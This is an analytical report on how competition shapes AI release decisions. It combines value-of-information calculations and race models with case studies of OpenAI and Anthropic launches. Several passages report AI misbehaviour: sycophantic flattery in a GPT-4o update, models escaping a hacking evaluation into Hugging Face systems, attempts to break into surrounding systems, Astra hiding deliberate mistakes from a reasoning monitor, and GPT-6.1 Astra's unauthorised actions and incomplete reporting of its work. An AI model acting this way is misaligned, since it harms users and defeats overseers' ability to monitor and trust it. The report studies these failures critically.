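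A bill in Congress would give the government both early access to models and legal power over their release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA each covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to review the model for risks involving chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. Gottheimer argues that private evaluators can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

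If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. That answers part of Ball's complaint, since officials could not keep a model waiting indefinitely without giving a reason. But the deadline also makes staffing matter much more. If three developers submitted models in the same month and the NSA had enough specialists to examine only one properly, it could rush all three reviews or let two models through with their reviews unfinished. A developer could then announce that its model had been through the government's process, and customers could not tell whether anyone had finished testing it.

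## When is better information worth a delay if rivals do not wait?

Two more weeks with outside testers, or a month of government review, may reveal a dangerous flaw but may also let a rival launch first. A developer deciding whether to wait has to compare what it might learn with what it would lose by launching later.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before choosing. It equals the expected result of the best choice with the information minus the expected result of the best choice without it.

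A hypothetical company has a finished model. Releasing it would earn $15 million, and holding it back would earn nothing. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw, which would cause $100 million of harm after a release. A test would catch 80% of such flaws but would raise a false alarm for 5% of sound models. We assume for now that the company would pay for all the harm.

1. Without the test, releasing is worth 15 − 0.10 × 100 = 5. That is better than 0, so the company would release.
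2. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have the flaw. The test would catch 80 of them and miss 20. Of the 900 sound models, 45 would set off a false alarm and 855 would pass.
3. There would be 125 alarms, of which 80 (64%) would be real. Releasing after an alarm is worth 15 − 0.64 × 100 = −49, so the company would hold the model back and earn 0.
4. Of the 875 models that passed, 20 (about 2.3%) would have the flaw. Releasing after a pass is worth 15 − 2.3 = 12.7.
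5. Testing first is therefore worth 0.875 × 12.7 + 0.125 × 0 = 11.1.
6. The value of the test is 11.1 − 5 = 6.1.

The company should test first if it expects to lose less than 6.1 by waiting. If it loses 1 per week, it can wait up to six weeks. Even a perfect test would be worth only 8.5, so a company that expects to lose 10 by waiting should launch now.

The test would be worth more if the company could also respond to any alarm by spending 3 on repairs and then releasing a sound model. An alarm would then lead to a result worth 12 instead of 0, and the value of the test would rise to 7.6.

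### Who pays for the harm

Developers rarely pay for all the harm their models cause. If hackers use a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the cost. Suppose the company expects to pay for only 30% of the harm, perhaps through lawsuits and lost customers, so that a flaw costs it 30:

- Releasing now is worth 15 − 0.10 × 30 = 12.
- Releasing after an alarm is worth 15 − 0.64 × 30 = −4.2, so the company would still hold the model back.
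- Releasing after a pass is worth 15 − 0.023 × 30 = 14.3, so testing first is worth 0.875 × 14.3 = 12.5.

The test is now worth only 0.5 to the company, though it prevents as much harm as before. If the company pays for 20% of the harm, releasing after an alarm is worth 15 − 0.64 × 20 = 2.2, so it would release despite the alarm.

| Share of harm the company pays for | Releasing now | Releasing after an alarm | Testing first | Value of the test |
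|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | −49 | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| 30% | 12 | −4.2 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 13 | 2.2 | 13 | 0 |

The company stops acting on alarms once its share falls below 15/64, or about 23%. It might still run the test to satisfy customers or regulators, but the result would not affect the launch.

Competition adds to the problem because a later release may earn less. If a rival launched during the test, a company that paid for all the harm should still have waited as long as its release earned at least 8 instead of 15. A company that paid for 30% of the harm would regret waiting if the rival reduced its earnings by more than 0.6, from 15 to below 14.4.

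A cheap repair helps here too. If the company that pays for 20% could repair the model for 3, it would do so after an alarm rather than release a model that is probably flawed. The test would then be worth 1.2 to the company.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Free information cannot make the expected result worse for someone deciding alone, because they can ignore it, but it can in a race, because rivals respond to what they learn.

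*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's skill between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

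A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, each team has a 50% chance of winning if neither knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, or half a percentage point. But it adds a one-percentage-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams stay fully safe. In general, with n teams, each chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

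If each team knows only its own skill, a weak team takes more risk, because it will probably lose if it is careful. In this example, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its skill, so a team with a skill of 0.5 would choose 0.25.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the outcome depends on the gap between the teams. Say the leader is ahead by 0.2. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and would prefer that to losing. The leader therefore keeps lowering its safety level until it reaches 0.2. At that level the other team could not win even with no precautions, so the leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

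Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these average risks for the example:

| What the teams know | The winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about skill | 1 | 0% |
| Their own skill | Half its skill | 33% |
| Everyone's skill | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 42% |

If each team knows only its own skill, the danger is high only when both teams are weak, because a weak team wins only against another weak team. If the teams also know each other's skill, the danger is high whenever they are close in skill, even if both are excellent.

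Less enmity makes the race safer. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 lowers the last figure in the table from 42% to 23%. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When no team has any information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60%.

### When it helps to know about rivals

In that model, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, and calls a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely.

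In this model, competitors who learn that they are far apart in skill compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut corners. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. In one example, the second effect becomes stronger once a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, on a scale where skill runs from 0 to 1.44. As in the earlier model, competitors who don't know their own skill are never more dangerous than those who know only their own.

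Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information could have prevented some of that rush. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, even though it knew it was ahead. That does not fit the claim that rivals compete less when they know they are far apart.

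It is unclear how decisive the race between AI companies is. Customers can switch between models, so a small lead rarely wins the whole market. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when a new technology builds on an existing one, as most frontier models do. They also find that races become more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. In AI the loser's precautions do matter, since the company that finishes second usually still releases its model.

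In both models, each competitor chooses its level of safety once, but AI companies can watch each other and react, which gives them another use for information about rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

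The outcome depends on how great that risk is:

- At low risk, both firms race.
- At intermediate risk, they may race or may slow down to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. Both would be better off slowing down, but neither can achieve this alone.
- At high risk, racing all the time stops making sense. The leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

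Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices, so it gains more by cheating. At intermediate risk, the firms can keep to a slower pace only if each notices the other's cheating soon enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that, in a race where firms can stop for good, they develop the technology to a more dangerous level when their information about each other is less timely.

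These results conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' because competitors use information differently in the two kinds of race. Teams that choose only once use it to decide how much to skimp on safety, while firms that keep adjusting use it to check that nobody is cheating. AI companies release new models every few months, so their situation seems closer to the second kind of race. That kind of race also gives them a reason to let an outside evaluator such as METR compare their unreleased models.

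### Knowing about your own model's hazards

None of this is a reason to avoid testing a model for flaws. Armstrong and colleagues say that teams are safer if they do not know their own capability, but by capability they mean a team's skill at building AI first. Each team in their model knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster, because it chose that level of risk. The invented company in the first example does not know its risk, so its test is useful.

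*Safety Not Guaranteed* comes closer to the company's problem. It models when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

Information about hazards can also help rivals cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the risk. If real firms underestimate it, they may race when slowing down would serve them better. Credible evidence of a danger that all their models share could persuade them to slow down. A company that publishes such evidence about a rival's model has a motive to exaggerate, so an independent estimate should be easier to believe. But if an evaluator wrongly reported that the risk was low, both firms might speed up.

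One test can reveal both kinds of information. If the company behind Heron, the invented model from earlier, published that Heron broke into 9 of 20 practice networks, rivals would learn how dangerous such models are and how far behind they were. The company could limit this by sharing the flaw and its fix with other developers immediately and waiting until launch to publish the score.

### Have rivals shortened testing?

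In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o, which it had launched that May, into one week. One person told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to examine its newest models from months to days. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to stay ahead of rivals. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had six months and found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months.

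A short test is worth less if it finds fewer flaws. Suppose the invented company could run a one-week test that caught only 40% of flaws, with the same rate of false alarms. That test would be worth 2.7, compared with 6.1 for the full test, so the company should run the full test if the loss from the extra weeks of delay is less than 3.4.

These accounts come mostly from unnamed people and concern one company, so they do not show how common the problem is. Shorter testing can also reflect better methods. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it could now improve its models with less training than before, so it was releasing them more often and needed tests that could keep up.

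*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some separate evidence that competition itself encourages risk-taking. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind and wanted to catch up found unsafe choices attractive. Participants' general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices once the analysis controlled for position and earlier play. A real company might behave differently because, unlike people playing a simplified game, it has a risk team to advise it and customers to lose. But the result is a reason to look hardest at the analysis of a developer that is trying to catch up.

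Since 2025, outside evaluators have gained more access to Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI delayed releases and training in 2026 over safety concerns. But critics were still complaining in February 2026 about how little time outside testers got. Without regular figures on how long people tested each model and what they found, it is hard to tell whether the typical release now gets more scrutiny or less.

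### If a rival is careless

Under the marginal-risk clause of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
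- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The case for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if criminals can easily use another model. Suppose a rival has published the weights of a model that is as good at hacking as OpenAI's. A filter on OpenAI's model would still block some legitimate security work, but an attacker would download the rival's model instead.

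In the invented company's example, the decision depends heavily on the estimate of marginal risk. If 80% of the harm from the flaw would happen anyway because of a rival's model, the release adds only 20 of harm. The calculation is then the same as for the company that bears 20% of the harm, and releasing makes sense even after an alarm. This time it is also the right choice for society, provided the 80% estimate is correct. If the true figure is 60%, the release adds 40 of harm, and going ahead after an alarm is worth 15 − 0.64 × 40 = −10.6. A developer that wants to launch has an incentive to believe the higher figure, so someone else should make the estimate.

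The main objection is that clauses like this could start a race to the bottom. OpenAI wrote the third condition to prevent one, but that condition only requires the company to keep stronger safeguards than the careless developer. If five companies have safeguards that block 95% of dangerous requests and a sixth releases a model that blocks 50%, all five could cut their safeguards to 55% and still satisfy the third condition. The first condition should stop them, but each company might judge its own cut too small to matter, and the cuts would add up.

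OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object to companies making such judgements alone. They argue that governments, academics and civil society should help set and oversee the limits on risk.

Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. In its ordinary judgements about whether safeguards are good enough, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework does not attach the three conditions to these judgements, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

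### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped this promise in February 2026. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

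It now makes three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two apply to models that reach its threshold for automating AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
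| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

If Anthropic's promise to pause depends on its rivals' caution, they have a reason to be careful. With an unconditional promise, they can benefit from Anthropic's pause and keep racing.

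A strict pledge can also distort the analysis. When a company has promised to stop at a threshold, its staff know that finding a model above it could ruin the business, which puts pressure on them to conclude that it falls just below. Without an automatic pause, they can describe the risk more frankly.

The table leaves out the most likely situation. Anthropic will often have competitors close behind and know little about how safe their unreleased models are. It could not show in that situation that it was clearly ahead or that every competitor was being careful, so neither promise to delay would apply. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but outsiders cannot hold it to that. Critics can also reasonably worry that other developers will treat the change as permission to drop their own promises.

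Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports each side. The risk in it depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm that is behind achieves nothing by pausing. That supports Anthropic's decision to make its firmest promise about the case where it leads. But when the risk is high enough, the leader should slow down out of self-interest even if its rival keeps racing, because a disaster would also destroy the leader's business. With misuse, by contrast, even a company in third place can prevent some attacks by keeping good safeguards on its own AI model.

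### What delay costs everyone else

Delay costs the developer earnings, the only loss counted so far, but it also deprives users of benefits such as a better tool for finding diseases or fixing software. If users would gain 10 from the invented company's release, on top of the company's 15, the value of the test to society falls from 6.1 to 4.9, because holding back any model, including a sound one that sets off a false alarm, now means a larger loss. Any loss to users during the test itself would reduce the value further.

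Delaying a release can help or hurt the people who defend computer systems. Software maintainers may need the time to fix flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. But security teams may need the model itself, especially if attackers already have a similar one. When Anthropic shut down Mythos 5 in June 2026, American security teams lost a model they were using. Giving early access only to vetted defenders can often help both maintainers and security teams.

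The developer's lost sales can be a poor guide to what the public loses. Suppose a delay costs the invented company 4 in sales, but most of its customers buy a rival's model that is nearly as good. Society might then lose only 1. The test is worth 6.1 to society, counting only the company's original 15, so it would easily justify the wait. But to a company that pays for 30% of the harm, the test would be worth only 0.5, less than the 4 in lost sales. Competition therefore tends to increase the developer's loss from waiting while reducing the public's. The exception is when the rival's model is much more dangerous, because customers who switch to it may increase the risk. A decision package should list lost sales and users' losses separately, along with the models customers would probably use in the meantime.

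## Has the analysis changed actual release decisions?

Five cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what OpenAI and Anthropic do with their own analysis. The useful questions about each case are what analysis existed, who prepared it, when it arrived, which alternatives the company considered and what changed. The five cases exclude the June 2026 limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 because those came from the US government.

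### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had analysed the update before launching it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual checks. Staff run automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and check whether malicious users could get harmful help. Experienced model designers spend time talking to the model, and a small number of users try the new version in an A/B test. For this update, the automated tests and the A/B test looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

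OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update because users in the A/B test had liked the model, and later said this was the wrong call. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers.

The A/B tests were also badly suited to finding this flaw. Among other changes, OpenAI had started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests used the same kind of rating as a measure of success, so a model that had learned to flatter users would tend to do well. The testers' doubts deserved more weight than they got because those doubts did not depend on what users enjoyed.

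The launch process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were studying related problems. In its account, OpenAI mentions only two options, launching the update or withholding it. The company could also have asked the uneasy testers what felt wrong and spent a few days writing a test for it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was finished within a week of the launch, but it could not reverse anything people had already done on the model's advice.

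After the analysis failed to stop this launch, OpenAI changed its rules for later ones. It said it would treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and testers' impressions were the only evidence against the model. It also began adding tests for sycophancy.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. The company gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains how Anthropic reached this decision.

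Early in training, the model looked likely to be very capable. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it set aside 24 hours to check a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February. Tests then showed that it could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about. Anthropic announced the limited release on 7 April.

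Anthropic's staff did much of the testing, but outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model for risks such as hacking and loss of control. The findings arrived in time to change the terms of release.

The restriction did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as the company confirms in a footnote. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The assessment did not cover customers using the model to hack.

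People discussing *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* disagreed about what the footnote meant. One reading was that the policy had failed to restrict a dangerous model. A commenter replied that the model might pose a specific threat that the policy was not meant to address. On either reading, Anthropic's leaders acted on the analysis voluntarily, since they could apparently have released the model to everyone without breaking their own policy. They might do so with another model.

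The analysis also had gaps. Early internal versions of the model took some reckless actions, and Anthropic found problems in its safety processes only after staff had used the model. Late in testing, the company discovered oversights that could have made it underestimate the model's abilities. It published a separate assessment of the risk from misaligned behaviour with some passages removed, and said it would later show these to some external reviewers. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company did not explain, when its policy required it to, how the model changed its risk analysis.

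Anthropic presents the limited release as a way to give defenders priority. It was still developing the safeguards for a general release, so the main alternative was probably to wait. By June it had another option, which was to release two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### The tests behind the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a hacking evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face. Someone had to decide that the evaluation was safe to run, though nobody was deciding whether to release a model at the time.

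It is unclear what review, if any, the test runs had to pass. An evaluation could easily fall outside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which mainly covered planned releases and unusually capable internal agents.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products were off during the incident, as part of its testing procedure. Testers often have a good reason to turn safeguards off, but doing so leaves the test environment as the main barrier between the model and the outside world. OpenAI later tested its product safeguards against what had happened and concluded that they would have prevented it. In a useful review beforehand, reviewers would have asked what would stop the models if the test environment failed, which they could have done without knowing about any particular flaw.

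OpenAI then introduced safeguards that had apparently been missing. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted use and new behaviour tests that a model based on Astra, OpenAI's next major model, had to pass before most staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all work in which Astra models used tools, and paused any work that did not comply with the new rules. The hacking evaluation, ExploitGym, now stays offline throughout each run. In November, OpenAI added its three-stage safety reviews.

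OpenAI also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. Without product safeguards, its GPT-5.6 Sol model tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This result became part of the argument for releasing Astra.

### GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests showed that Astra, then unreleased, was much better at hacking than earlier models. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It began testing its safeguards more heavily and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

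OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Some of the best evidence came from its own security experts, who gave Astra a goal and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken through the protections of a web browser. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the official version's security features. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official version. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system.

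Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found less cause for alarm. In its main test, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited that result to avoid the Critical rating, but it gave Astra that rating anyway. Its own experts' findings led to more caution than Irregular's results alone would have.

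OpenAI's leaders decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient after the usual Safeguards Report and a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Four private organisations had tried to get around the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The company launched Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first public warning.

OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, and planned to offer them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In the company's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for code that proves a flaw is exploitable with standard safeguards, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorised practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Defenders use such work to decide which flaws to fix first, and OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some of it.

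OpenAI also knew that Astra could be harder to monitor than its predecessor, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning. In one experiment, researchers told models to answer questions about dangerous subjects badly and to hide this. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent.

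The leaders therefore had to weigh two findings. Astra followed its instructions better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most tests, but its monitors would be less likely to notice if it tried to deceive them. The second finding makes the first less reassuring. On 9 September OpenAI expanded its published account to stress that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting. Outsiders cannot tell whether the leaders received this caution before they approved the launch.

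### Did OpenAI follow its rule for Critical models?

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model that reached the Critical hacking threshold until the company had specified which safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI seems to have specified them only loosely, and after the first warning.

On 7 August, OpenAI listed new controls but paused only the work that did not meet them. On 18 August, it was still rewriting the framework. On 28 August, it restarted its largest planned training run after putting in place what it called new safety and security requirements. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical and, in the same post, described the safeguards that Critical models need.

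OpenAI wrote there that its safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from using Astra for the most serious kinds of hacking, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without permission. These aims are sensible, but they do not specify how many attacks the safeguards may miss or how quickly staff must stop a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticised the lower High standard for not making clear how much assurance would be enough. If OpenAI had a more precise standard for Critical models before the launch, it does not appear to have published it.

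Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on when Astra reached the threshold. If that was on 1 September, when the company confirmed the rating, OpenAI had at least described the safeguards by then. But Astra was probably just as good at hacking in early August, when OpenAI first tested it and continued some of the work. A rule that applies only once a company has confirmed a dangerous result gives the company a reason to delay confirming it. It would be safer to apply the rule as soon as the company cannot rule out the danger.

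OpenAI was also writing the requirements while preparing the model that had to meet them. If its engineers could not make a safeguard work in time, the company could have lowered the requirement. Outsiders have no evidence that it did. If OpenAI had published the requirements before it knew how Astra would perform, they could have checked.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after launching Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. One reason was the unauthorised behaviour that came with the model's greater persistence. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain on a second problem, how the model reported its work to users. For example, if a model changes ten files to fix a fault in one, the programmer needs to know about all the changes.

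OpenAI decided that the model's two faults mattered more than its real improvement in persistence, and withheld it in September 2026. OpenAI had promised to withhold models because of their behaviour after it launched the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite doubts about how that model behaved.

But the public evidence is thin. In the remarks CBS News quoted, Jain did not say who ran the tests, what scores the model got or whether the company had considered a limited release. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had raised its requirements after the summer's incidents.

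### The five cases compared

| Case | Analysis | Who prepared it | When it arrived | Alternatives on record | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Automated tests, testers' impressions and an A/B test | OpenAI staff | Before launch | Withholding the update | Nothing before launch; OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
| Mythos Preview | Tests of hacking, behaviour and other risks | Anthropic staff and outside groups | From training until the limited release | General release | Only selected organisations got access |
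| Hugging Face tests | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None | New checks on training, evaluation and internal use |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking tests, behaviour tests and a Safeguards Report | OpenAI staff and outside testers | From early August, four weeks before launch | Pausing some work, and limiting features | A later launch, with hacking features restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of behaviour and persistence | OpenAI researchers | Before the planned October release | None | OpenAI withheld the model |

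With Mythos Preview and both Astra models, the company held something back after its analysts found a problem. This suggests analysis can change a release, but other explanations are possible.

### Who tells the story

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the record themselves. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is fairly easy to believe because it makes the company look bad, but its account of Astra needs more checking because it makes the company look careful.

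In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official says that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. Earlier that week, OpenAI staff had said at a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. These statements make it likely that the delay was real, but they are weaker evidence about the reason for it, since the official was repeating what OpenAI had said.

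Companies also choose what to leave out. The public learned about the shortened testing of 2024 and 2025 from anonymous newspaper sources.

### The releases nobody hears about

Companies rarely publish long accounts of releases that went well, so the testers' doubts about GPT-4o are hard to interpret. OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year to May 2025. If its testers had felt uneasy about all five and four turned out fine, their unease would have been a weak warning, and the decision to launch the sycophantic version would look more reasonable. If they had felt uneasy only about that version, ignoring them would have been a much worse mistake.

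Successful analysis can also go unnoticed. If a risk team persuades its company to repair a filter two weeks before launch, customers see only an ordinary, on-time release. The five cases therefore cannot show how often analysis changes a decision. A company could show this by recording what its analysts recommended for each release and whether its leaders agreed, then publishing the totals each year. For example, it might report that analysts had asked for changes to six of 20 releases and that its leaders had agreed to four.

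### Commercial reasons for caution

A company may also restrict or delay a model for business reasons. Anthropic could have limited Mythos Preview because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone, or because it wanted closer ties with large customers. OpenAI had good reason to reassure customers and officials after the Hugging Face incident, regardless of what its tests of Astra showed. It cites both the incident and the first Astra results as reasons for strengthening its safeguards in August, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay either would have caused alone.

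Comparing the restrictions with the findings helps separate these explanations. Both companies had found that their models were dangerously good at hacking. Anthropic allowed its partners to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, but a company that was merely short of computing power would have had no reason to limit how they used it. OpenAI released most of Astra widely and held back the most advanced hacking features. If it had wanted a delay for commercial reasons, it would more likely have held back the whole product. This is fairly strong evidence that analysis shaped the terms of both releases, though both companies may also have had business reasons.

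The same check does not help much with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI withheld the whole model, which is consistent with a problem in its general behaviour but also with most commercial explanations. OpenAI gave up relatively little by withholding it, because customers could keep using the Astra model launched that month. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a few days earlier it had disclosed that its models had accessed public information on the websites of two US government agencies. Another incident would have been especially damaging at that point. Jain's explanation may still be the main one, and OpenAI could make it more convincing by publishing the model's scores alongside the scores it required.

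## Can decision-makers rely on analysis they cannot check themselves?

When OpenAI's leaders approved GPT-6 Astra, they had to weigh its better behaviour in most tests against the finding that it was harder to monitor. Few chief executives could work out alone how much the difficulty of monitoring the model undermined the evidence of better behaviour, so most have to trust the people who ran the tests. Company directors and ministers usually know even less, and may have only a few days to decide.

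Directors sometimes have to approve the analysis as well as read it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its Risk Reports. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, Anthropic's policy also requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

*LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of using language models to review safety cases, mentions documents of several hundred pages for safety-critical systems. At two minutes a page, a director would need ten hours just to read 300 pages, before checking anything in them. The study concluded that language models could help with reviews but could not yet replace human reviewers.

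AI systems also write some of this material. Human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The same could easily happen with safety analysis if models draft it faster than people can read it.

### What a decision-maker has to understand

A good safety case used to be evidence that somebody understood the system, because nobody could have written it otherwise. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this no longer follows when developers are in a hurry and AI can write a convincing document. They propose checking the decision-maker's understanding directly. It has to cover four things:

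- The safety argument: why the analysts think the system is safe enough, and on what evidence.
- The system in its setting: what the model can reach, who will use it and which controls surround it.
- The decision: what it is meant to achieve, and what happens if it is wrong.
- The framing: why the company is choosing between these options and not others.

A chief executive could master the first three and still make a bad decision because she was answering the wrong question.

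The analysts first document the basis for this understanding by adding several checks to an ordinary safety case. They ask whether the argument is coherent, whether evidence supports each claim, and whether the simplifications are accurate enough. For Heron, the invented model, they would have to explain why 20 practice networks can adequately stand in for real ones. They also compare the argument with outside knowledge and explain any surprises. An unusually neat argument should make them suspicious, since its writers may have left out facts that don't fit.

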